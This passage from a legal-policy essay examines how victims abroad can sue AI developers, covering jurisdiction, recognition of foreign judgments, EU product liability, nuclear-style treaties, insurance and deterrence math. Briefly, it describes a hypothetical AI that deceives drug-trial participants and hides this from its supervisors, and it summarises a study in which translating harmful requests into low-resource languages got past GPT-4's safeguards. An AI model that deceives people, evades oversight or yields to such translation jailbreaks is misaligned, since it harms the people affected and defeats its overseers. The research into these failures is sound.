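Whytock and Robertson warned in 2011 that courts can send a claimant's case abroad under a lenient test, then refuse to honor the resulting judgment under a stricter one. The two stories only partly support this warning. Fraud was the main reason the Ecuadorian judgment failed, and a judge in 2001 could not have detected it because it had not yet happened. Nicaragua's special law did not exist in 1995, when the Texas judge sent the workers' case abroad.

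Given those facts, the best reply to their proposal is that a judge deciding whether to dismiss has to predict how a foreign court will behave, while a judge deciding on recognition can examine what it did. Applying the stricter test earlier would not change that. It would also require American judges to judge entire foreign legal systems at the start of many cases, which would strain diplomatic relations. And since American courts have rarely refused to recognize a foreign judgment because a whole legal system was unfair, the stricter test might change few outcomes.

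Garnett, a law professor in Melbourne, sees no compelling reason for courts to use the same jurisdictional rules when deciding whether to recognize a foreign judgment as when first hearing a case, except within a federal system or under a treaty with uniform rules. A country can reasonably be more cautious about enforcing another court's decision than about making its own.

None of this explains why the claimant should bear the risk of a bad prediction when the defendant asked for the foreign court. Whytock (2023), in *Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation*, rejects the idea that American courts are generally biased against foreigners, but he sees evidence of bias in forum non conveniens rulings, which is a reason to watch the dismissal stage closely. He cites a study of more than 90,000 federal civil actions in which foreigners won 63 percent of their cases against Americans, probably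 because they pursued only strong ones.

A judge can reduce the risk, without condemning any country's courts, by writing a dismissal order that lets the claimant return if an American court later refuses to honor the foreign judgment through no fault of hers. Such a clause would not have helped the claimants in the Ecuadorian case, but it would protect a claimant who won honestly in a court that turned out to be unfair. In the Bhopal case, the appeals court removed a promise to pay that would have given similar but weaker protection.

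Sometimes the system works as American judges say it should. After a helicopter crashed into the Yangtze River in 1994, two Chinese companies sued its maker, Robinson Helicopter, in Los Angeles. Robinson argued that the case belonged in China and said it would abide by a final judgment there. The Chinese companies won about $6.5 million in a court in Hubei province, and a federal court in California ordered Robinson to pay. The appeals court upheld that order in 2011, 17 years after the crash.

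### Assets in the victim's country

A claimant doesn't need a foreign court to recognize her judgment if the developer has money in her own country. If a bank in Nairobi pays the developer for its chatbot, for example, Njeri could ask a Kenyan court to order the bank to pay her instead. A local subsidiary's money is harder to reach unless she also has a judgment against the subsidiary. The Ecuadorian residents ran into this problem in Canada.

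A developer that wants to keep selling in a country also has a commercial reason to pay judgments from that country's courts. That reason disappears if the company does no business there. European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos it took from the internet. France, Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 when the company ignored the French regulator's orders. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that EU data protection law does not apply to it.

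In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, saying that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines. The regulators can't use California's recognition statute, which excludes fines, or the Hague treaty, which doesn't cover administrative matters. The Dutch regulator has considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which could at least make travel to Europe risky for them.

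People who could sue Clearview at home did better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave a group of Americans a 23 percent stake in the company because it could not afford a large cash payment.

Unlike the regulators, a private victim abroad can at least ask a California judge to recognize her court award, because compensation is not a fine. She would still have to show that the foreign court had jurisdiction over a company with no local business.

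### When the developer is Chinese

American and European victims face these problems in reverse when the developer is in China. Suppose a hospital in Ohio uses a model from DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, and the model's advice injures a patient. The model is open-weight, so the hospital could download it and run it on its own computers, as anyone can. The patient would normally sue the hospital, but she may also want to sue DeepSeek if the hospital can't pay or was not at fault. An Ohio court might find that it has no jurisdiction over a company whose only link to the state is a file it put online for everyone.

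If the court has jurisdiction, the patient has to deliver the papers. China belongs to a 1965 treaty on serving court documents and does not accept service by mail from abroad. She has to have the papers translated into Chinese and send them to the Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery. This can take a year or more. If at least six months pass and she has no certificate of delivery despite reasonable efforts, the treaty allows an American judge to give judgment without it.

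Some American judges have let claimants serve Chinese companies by email, while others think China's objection to service by mail also rules out email. Even if an Ohio judge allows it, a Chinese court can later refuse to enforce the judgment if the defendant did not receive a proper summons. Service is easier if the developer has an American subsidiary that can accept the papers for it. In *Volkswagen v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court let a claimant serve the German carmaker through its American subsidiary without using the Hague Service Convention.

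Chinese courts recognize foreign judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, which roughly means that the other country's courts would do the same for Chinese judgments. France, Italy and Spain have such treaties with China, but the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom do not. In 2017 a court in Wuhan recognized a California judgment, citing the Robinson case as proof of reciprocity. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has since made reciprocity easier to show.

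The patient could still lose on other grounds. Under amendments that took effect in January 2024, a Chinese court must refuse a judgment if the foreign court lacked an appropriate connection to the dispute, or if recognition would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. The Chinese court can also refuse punitive damages that far exceed the actual loss. The Wuhan case was a private dispute over a share sale, so it is weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat a large injury award against a prominent AI company.

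She could avoid the need for recognition by suing in Hangzhou, where the court's jurisdiction over DeepSeek would not be in dispute, but she would probably recover much less than in Ohio. Otherwise she has to collect from assets outside China, such as fees that American customers owe the developer, and a company that gives its model away may have few such assets.

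## Rules that name a local defendant or a single court in advance

Legislators can settle some of these disputes before anyone is hurt. They can make a domestic company liable for harm caused by a foreign developer, or specify which courts hear the claims, as the Montreal Convention does for airline passengers. The EU is about to try the first method with AI. The nuclear industry has worked under a strict version of the second since the 1960s.

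### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* of the European Parliament and Council (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new directive covers only products that reach the EU market after December 8, so a chatbot already on sale by then stays under the old rules. Courts will have to decide when an update turns an old model into a new product.

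The main change for AI is that a "product" now includes software, even if the company gives it away. Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* quotes a passage from the directive's preamble that treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt, but only if its makers develop or supply it outside a business.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses a customer's money. The directive would not cover the Australian mayor's damaged reputation either.

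Anyone who suffers a covered harm can claim, including a third-party victim, and a developer can't use its terms of service to limit its liability. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, as long as the cap was no lower than €70 million, but the new one drops that option.

### Who answers for a foreign manufacturer

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, it remains liable, but the victim can also claim against others:

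- the importer, meaning whoever places the foreign product on the EU market;
- the manufacturer's authorized representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for it;
- a fulfillment company, which stores, packs or ships the product, if the EU has no importer or representative;
- a distributor, if the victim can't identify any liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

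Some online platforms have the same duty as distributors. If several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

### If Njeri lived in Hamburg

Suppose Njeri, the hypothetical patient whose kidneys failed after she followed a chatbot's advice, lived in Hamburg instead of Nairobi. The chatbot's developer is in San Francisco and supplies it to Europeans through an Irish subsidiary.

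She first has to show that the directive governs her claim. Fossati points out that the directive has no rule on jurisdiction or on which cross-border cases it covers. It applies only if choice-of-law rules select the law of an EU country. Under Rome II, a German court would normally apply German law because she lives in Germany and the chatbot is on sale there.

She would then argue that the Irish subsidiary is the importer. The subsidiary may reply that it only handles contracts and billing, and that the developer supplies the chatbot directly. If she wins that argument, she can sue the subsidiary in Germany, where she was hurt, and collect from it in Ireland without going to a California court.

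To win, she still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A German judge can apply that presumption without help from an American court, even if the files are in San Francisco.

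But a defendant has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. The Irish subsidiary could say that it has never had its parent's safety tests, so Njeri should try to sue the developer as well.

The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Fossati thinks those rules could include the EU's AI Act. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

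The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Njeri then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. Her expert might ask the model the same question 200 times and find that it approves the dangerous combination of medicines 60 times. Even if nobody can explain why, the judge could presume a defect, and the developer would then have to disprove it.

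The developer's best defense may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be strong for neural networks, whose behavior even their makers struggle to predict. But the knowledge that counts includes whatever emerges while the developer still controls the product, and a company that can update its chatbot keeps control after release. It would therefore have to keep up with new research on the model's failures.

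If a pharmacist also made a mistake, the developer still owes Njeri the full amount. The same rule would apply if a user committed a crime with the help of a defective chatbot. It would help less in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because a manager's decision not to call the police is not obviously a product defect.

### A chatbot with no importer

The list of local defendants works best for physical goods. If a developer with no European company sells chatbot subscriptions to Europeans from a Californian website, there is no storage or shipping company to sue. The developer might count as its own importer, but the victim could already sue the developer. An app store might be liable as a platform, but only if it made consumers think that it, or a company it controls, was supplying the chatbot, and then failed to name a liable company in the EU.

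The developer is still liable as the manufacturer, so the victim has a good legal claim but faces the same problems of establishing jurisdiction and collecting a judgment.

Fossati proposes new rules based on where the victim lives, which would give each claim one court and one law. That would end the uncertainty for European judges, but a victim collecting on the judgment in California would still have to meet that state's own test of jurisdiction.

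Victims are better off when a European company has built its own product on the developer's model. That company is the manufacturer of the finished product, so the victim has a local defendant, though it may be a start-up with no money. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The directive doesn't require any of these companies to carry insurance.

### Which countries are ready

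An EU directive requires member countries to pass laws, and until a country does, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, France and Ireland had not yet published one, and Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no visible progress.

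Germany passed its law in October, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline. Victims in countries that missed the deadline may have to rely on laws based on the 1985 directive, and lawyers disagree about whether those laws cover software. Ireland's delay matters less than its role as a base for AI companies suggests, because victims elsewhere in the EU would normally sue under the law of the country where they live.

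Countries must follow the directive closely but keep some choices. Finland will not allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will in most cases. Each country also decides how much to award for pain and suffering. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to use the presumption for complex products, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

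### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help people harmed by careless or deliberate misuse of a system that has no defect. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these people. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in certain cases they would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

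Members of the European Parliament argued over this again in October. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Reviving the 2022 text would still leave foreign victims with the same dispute over where they can sue. Fossati finds that the EU's AI legislation has neglected jurisdiction and choice of law.

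### Representatives and regulators

Under the AI Act, a developer outside the EU that supplies a general-purpose model there must appoint an authorized representative in the EU. Some open-source models that do not pose systemic risks are exempt from this requirement. The representative keeps technical documents and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

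The AI Act makes this representative answerable to regulators, but it doesn't entitle victims to compensation from the representative or require the representative to insure them. The Product Liability Directive, however, makes a foreign manufacturer's authorized representative liable to victims, and defines that role broadly enough that an AI Act representative seems to qualify. If courts agree, many victims of a chatbot supplied from California would have a local defendant.

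The local defendant might be a small compliance firm with few assets. Such a firm would have good reason to demand a deposit or insurance from the developer before taking the role, and victims could then collect from that.

### American proposals

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems and require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the country to accept court papers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. There was no widely reported vote on it by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

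Foreign carmakers already have to appoint an American agent to accept legal papers, and members of Congress have repeatedly proposed the same for manufacturers of other goods. With such an agent, the Ohio patient suing DeepSeek would avoid the long wait for papers to be delivered in China, but she would still have trouble establishing jurisdiction and collecting any judgment.

A legislature can try to give its courts jurisdiction by treating a company's appointment of a local representative as consent to be sued there. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treated a company's registration to do business in the state as consent to any lawsuit in its courts.

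Kenya could pass a similar law for AI developers. Because California accepts advance agreement to a foreign court's jurisdiction, the law might help Njeri collect. The developer would probably object that consent required by statute is not real agreement. Kenya could reduce the risk by also requiring each developer to keep a deposit in the country.

### How the nuclear treaties work

Two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, go much further than appointing an agent. If a nuclear plant has an accident, its operator is liable even if it wasn't careless, and victims can't sue anyone else, such as the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty part. The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and other member countries must enforce their judgments.

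The operator also has to carry insurance or other financial security. Tran gives the minimum amounts under the Paris system, including its supplementary treaty, as €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. Victims don't have to prove negligence, choose among defendants or argue about which court should hear the case, and they know there is money to compensate them.

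The treaties grew out of a bargain with industry. Tran writes that American companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because an accident could bankrupt them and private insurers would not cover the full risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy a limited amount of private insurance and backed it with a government guarantee.

### What caps and exclusions cost victims

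Limits on liability matter most after a large accident. Japan had joined neither treaty when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, and its law placed unlimited liability on the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). TEPCO has paid more than 11 trillion yen in compensation, roughly $70 billion, with a lot of government support. The €1.5 billion in the Paris system would have covered less than 3 percent of that. The Paris amounts are minimums, though, and some members, including Germany, set no limit on the operator's liability.

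Victims also lose the right to sue anyone but the named defendant. In *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power* (2020), American sailors who had taken part in the relief effort sued TEPCO and the reactors' designer, General Electric, in California, saying that radiation had made them ill. The federal appeals court applied California's governmental-interest test and chose Japanese law, under which only the operator was liable. That ended the claim against General Electric. The court also upheld the dismissal of the claims against TEPCO, leaving the sailors to sue in Japan.

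The treaties don't help people whose claim involves a country that never joined. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna system when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and farmers in Western Europe whose produce was contaminated had to seek compensation from their own governments. According to Tran, the two systems also operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other.

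### Who would be the operator of an AI model?

A nuclear accident happens at one plant with one operator. Tran doubts that anyone could identify an equivalent company for AI, since developers, start-ups and users all contribute to the result. If a treaty placed all liability on the local company that deploys a model, the developer would be immune, like General Electric. In Tran's example of a Southeast Asian medical chatbot, patients could sue only the start-up, not Meta.

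Placing liability on the developer would suit a chatbot like Njeri's much better, because the developer controls the model and can afford insurance. It is harder to defend when a hospital has changed an open model or ignored its warnings. A treaty could let the developer recover part of the cost from the hospital later, so the patient would not have to wait for the two to settle their shares.

Drafters would also have to choose the court. A power plant's operator is in the same country as the accident, but a chatbot's developer is usually in a different country from the person harmed. If the treaty named the developer's country, Njeri would have to sue in California, though a judge there could no longer dismiss her case in favor of a court abroad. If it named the country of injury, she could sue in Nairobi, and the United States would have to enforce the judgment.

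Tran also raises several practical problems. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and high insurance requirements might exclude companies from poorer countries. Damage such as gradual bias or the erosion of a culture has no clear date or victim. The nuclear treaties are a better model for a sudden disaster with many victims than for a single wrong medical answer, which an insurer could cover without government help.

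### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims without a trial. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization and the vaccine-sharing program Covax set up no-fault compensation for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects. Tran considers this a useful model for accidental injuries where courts and insurers are weak. But governments had urged people to take those vaccines, and it is less clear why taxpayers should pay for harm caused by private AI companies. Tran warns that taxpayer funding would leave the public with the losses while companies kept the profits.

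The AI industry could compensate victims instead. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes at least partly funded by AI companies and modeled on those that protect bank customers. The schemes would pay quickly when a lawsuit had little chance because the harm was unforeseeable or the case too expensive. They would also suit a person with a good claim against an unreachable foreign developer.

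The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent. These schemes may not cover a victim who can't collect from a Californian developer that is solvent and legally liable.

### Why the leading states may refuse

A treaty would do little for victims without the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Tran expects their rivalry to make agreement difficult, because each wants to protect its advantage and distrusts the other. Either country might also be willing to let victims abroad bear some of the losses.

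The nuclear industry accepted strict liability in return for limits on what it could owe, which gives some reason to hope that AI developers might do the same. But foreign victims now have so much trouble suing American AI developers that those companies have little reason to make the same trade. They might become more interested after a disaster, or if courts such as the one hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases began to keep foreign claims instead of dismissing them.

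Countries can set up a liability system without everyone's agreement, as they did for oil spills. Under a set of international treaties, tanker owners are strictly liable for spills up to a limit, and a fund financed by companies that receive oil provides further compensation. Victims sue in the country where the pollution caused damage. The United States stayed out and relies on its own law, but a large tanker from any country needs proof of insurance to enter a member's port. Countries without major AI developers could jointly require insurance from any developer that sells to their residents. A developer might stop selling in Kenya to avoid that cost, but it would be much less willing to stop selling in a group of 40 countries.

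## How much of the harm a developer can expect to pay for

Until countries agree on a treaty or require insurance, what a developer pays for harm abroad depends on how many victims sue and how far their cases get. This also affects people who will never sue, because the amount a developer expects to pay is supposed to make it careful before anyone gets hurt.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) describes the risks of powerful models in economic terms, as a cost that developers create and other people bear. Making developers pay for the harm gives them a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will run the test. One that expects to pay for a tenth of it would save only $300,000 by testing,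 so it won't run the test if it cares only about money.

### The bill for $1 billion of harm

A developer's expected payment is the sum, over all countries, of H × p × d × e:

- H is the harm done in that country;
- p is the chance that a court hears a victim's claim and she wins;
- d is the share of the harm that the court awards;
- e is the share of the award that she collects.

A hypothetical developer in California causes $1 billion of harm in a year, 20 percent of it in the United States and 80 percent abroad. American victims have a 50 percent chance of winning, and those who win collect full compensation. The developer therefore expects to pay them $200 million × 0.5, or $100 million. The table shows what it expects to pay for the other $800 million of harm under three sets of assumptions.

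| | p abroad | d abroad | e abroad | Paid abroad | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $18 million | $118 million |
| Home courts hear foreign victims | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | $96 million | $196 million |
| Home courts also award home-level damages | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | $320 million | $420 million |

In the baseline case, the developer pays 50 cents for each dollar of harm at home and about 2 cents for each dollar of harm abroad. Letting foreign victims sue in California raises the amount paid for harm abroad more than fivefold, but the developer still pays for less than a fifth of all the harm.

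The level of damages makes the biggest difference in this example. Raising it to the home level adds $224 million if foreigners can already sue in California. If they can't, the same change adds only $42 million, because few victims would win and those who did would collect half. Plaintiffs who defeat a forum motion but lose on choice of law receive less than a third of what they would have received by winning both.

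The ranking depends on the invented numbers, though a d of 0.3 may be too high for deaths. In the earlier comparison, the German and Indian awards for the same death were each about 11 percent of the Californian award.

The share also depends on how one values the harm. The example values an injury in Nairobi at Californian prices. If Kenyan awards are low only because Kenyan wages are low, one could argue that they compensate victims in full and that the harm itself is smaller. The $800 million would then be $240 million, and the developer would pay for 27 percent of the total instead of 12 percent. But on that view, a developer should also spend less on protecting people in poorer countries, which is hard to defend when the injury is kidney failure.

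The formula leaves out other deterrents, such as legal fees and bad publicity. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Foreign victims may also have less influence here, because a judge who dismisses their case early usually does so before their lawyers have seen many internal documents.

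### When American lawsuits protect everyone

Developers sell much the same model around the world, so a precaution they take because of American lawsuits often protects foreigners too. Suppose better medical testing costs the hypothetical developer $20 million and prevents a fifth of the harm everywhere. The developer's expected payments fall by $23.6 million, which is more than the testing costs. Nearly all of that saving comes from American claims, but the testing also prevents $160 million of harm abroad.

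This is a serious objection to the idea that developers will neglect foreigners unless foreigners can sue. The California Supreme Court relied on much the same reasoning in *Stangvik*, the heart valve case. When Boeing corrected the 737 MAX's software, passengers in every country benefited.

The objection is weaker when the precaution is expensive. If the same testing cost $50 million, it would still be worth doing, since it prevents $200 million of harm. But the developer would save only $23.6 million by testing, or $39.2 million if California courts heard foreign claims. Its savings would exceed the cost only if those courts also awarded home-level damages, which would raise the savings to $84 million.

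That calculation is based on strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for any harm that still occurs. If a court would consider it careless to skip the $50 million test, running the test could save the developer the whole $118 million. A negligence rule can therefore lead a developer to take enough care even when victims collect only part of their losses. But the developer must be able to predict what courts will consider reasonable, which is difficult with a technology this new.

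Some precautions work only in one place. OpenAI can't refer a threat in British Columbia to the police there unless someone has decided whom to call and when. A crisis line for Americans is of little use to a suicidal teenager in Manila. Testing a model's medical advice in English may not uncover its mistakes in Swahili.

A model's safeguards can work much less well in some languages than in others. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79 percent of the requests when the researchers could try several of these languages, and with less than 1 percent in English. That model is long out of date, but developers still have to pay for testing in each language.

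Suppose $5 million of Swahili testing would prevent $100 million of harm in East Africa. At the starting point in the table, the developer expects to pay only $2.25 million for that harm, so it skips the testing. A negligence rule would not change this, because the developer would save at most $2.25 million by testing. If California courts heard the claims, the developer would expect to pay $12 million even if damages were set at low foreign levels, and the testing would be worth its cost. Access to the developer's home court therefore matters most for precautions that lawsuits by American victims can't prompt.

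### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

A private lawsuit has already cost one developer much more than the hypothetical $100 million for American victims. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco. Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had broken the law by getting millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 per claimed book after fees and expenses.

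The settlement is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for injuries, because American copyright law gave the authors unusual power. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages, normally $750 to $150,000 per work, without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. The authors could also sue together in one class action. People injured by a chatbot have no fixed minimum award and would find a class action much harder to bring.

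A copyright owner can get statutory damages only if she registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. According to Bricker Graydon's *Anthropic AI*, the Anthropic class covered only registered works so that every member could claim statutory damages. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), the owner had to register a book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

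Foreign authors could take part on the same terms. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that a British author or German publisher with a registered book was potentially in the class, but that foreigners are less likely to have registered. Most have no reason to register, because the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, doesn't let copyright depend on registration.

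A Professor Bishop objected that the settlement left out more than 2 million foreign and unregistered works (AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026)). The judge overruled all the objections. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* estimates that the class included about 7 percent of the roughly seven million works Anthropic had pirated. We can't tell from either figure how many foreign authors lost out, because the rule also excluded Americans who had not registered, and some of the seven million files were probably duplicates.

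A foreign author outside the class can still sue, and American law doesn't require her to register a foreign book first. But without timely registration, she can recover only her actual loss and any profits Anthropic made from the infringement. For one book, that may be less than a lawyer charges for a day. In the formula, she has a good chance of being heard and could collect in full, but d is close to zero. She may not do better at home, as the plaintiffs in *Clare v. Meta* found in Canada.

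### Harm beyond a developer's means

The formula also assumes that the developer can pay the damages. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the threat of damages can't make a company careful about harm that would cost more than it can pay. If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company would pay no more if the harm were twice as great.

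OpenAI shows how quickly a developer could reach that point. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It could easily pay the $118 million in the example, or even a settlement like Anthropic's, as long as investors keep funding it. But they fund it because they expect large profits later, and a disaster could end both the funding and the prospect of those profits.

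Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programs. In the table below, the developer's expected cost is the price of the program plus $5 billion times the probability of a catastrophe. The last column adds the price of the program to the full expected harm.

| Program | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Cost to everyone |
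|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, which is the worst one for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better, because a developer that takes more care may persuade a jury that it owes nothing. On these figures, negligence works better only if the advanced program would satisfy a jury, in which case the developer pays $50 million for it to avoid an expected cost of $60 million. If only the comprehensive program would satisfy a jury, the developer saves money by staying with the basic one and accepting the risk of bankruptcy.

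Ramakrishnan also worries that a developer might rush out a riskier model after a disaster but before the verdict. If it expects to go bankrupt, it has little left to lose and might hope to earn enough from the new model to survive.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could increase the money available to victims and lead a cautious outsider, the insurer, to examine the model before release. Weil proposes that legislators require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor persuade investors to set aside enough money could not release the model.

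AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers that sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI losses, the Financial Times reported that November. These exclusions mainly concern businesses that use AI. If a hospital's policy doesn't cover its chatbot, a patient has more reason to sue the developer, but the developer may not have much insurance either. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. In the invented example, $300 million would be enough to pay foreign victims at foreign rates but not at American ones.

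Insurers can price the risk that one hospital makes a mistake. They find it much harder to cover a fault in a model that thousands of hospitals use, because all the claims would come at once. Tran notes that some large insurers are piloting policies for chatbot errors. But relying on private insurance could deepen inequality in compensation, because many countries have weak insurance markets.

### Charging developers for near misses

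Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. He would make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

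Current American law would make such an award difficult. Weil acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness and dislike punitive awards that are many times the ordinary damages. This award would be 200 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but neither can overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

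The amount may also be too low. If only one in ten such deployments led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The jury would have to award $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Weil recognizes the related problem that his plan works badly if warning signs are unlikely to appear before a catastrophe.

Borders make both problems worse. If most of a model's users are abroad, many of its near misses will be too. If the drug trial took place in Kenya and a California judge sent the participants home to sue, they might receive ordinary compensation under Kenyan law. But they would be unlikely to win anything close to $2 billion in punitive damages, and an American court might refuse to enforce such an award. The developer would therefore pay very little for a risk that threatened everyone, including Californians.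 This gives Americans a reason of their own to let foreign victims sue in the United States. Weil thinks a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, especially between the United States and China, would help a lot but may not be feasible.

### Doubts about relying on lawsuits

Several researchers think lawsuits can play only a supporting role. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey wrote a primer on AI liability for RAND, an American research organization, and barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024) reprints its main findings. They expect careless developers to face considerable liability and think developers will have strong reasons to settle. But they are unsure how courts will treat harm that a user causes with a model, and expect states to disagree, as they do about gun makers' liability. Some developers may also ignore a serious risk because they don't believe in it, however large the possible damages.

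Ramakrishnan's later article adds that liability can discourage a developer from looking for dangers. A company that investigates whether its model has hurt people may produce the evidence that makes it lose in court. This matters more for AI than for most products, because developers have much of the expertise and information needed to understand the risks. Legislators could impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate, but Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and wants independent inspectors to check developers before harm occurs. He favors regulation more than he did in 2024, when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature.

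Weil responds to this kind of argument that regulators also have to estimate the risks, earlier and with less information than a jury. He also thinks a regulator can make companies follow known safety practices but can't easily make them invent better ones, whereas a company that has to pay for every accident has a reason to keep looking for improvements. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on the developer expecting to pay, and the example suggests that it may expect to pay very little for harm abroad.

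*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for inspection by government-authorized private bodies in return for protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. If that protection covered harm abroad, families like those in Tumbler Ridge could lose their American claims under a system in which their own government had no say. They would still benefit if the inspections made the model safer, but inspectors would also need to check foreign languages and local emergency procedures.

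Experts disagree about what else would work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 types of legal and policy measures. They had limited confidence in most of them, preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and rated mandatory audits among the least promising. But they answered in early 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

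### California's case against OpenAI

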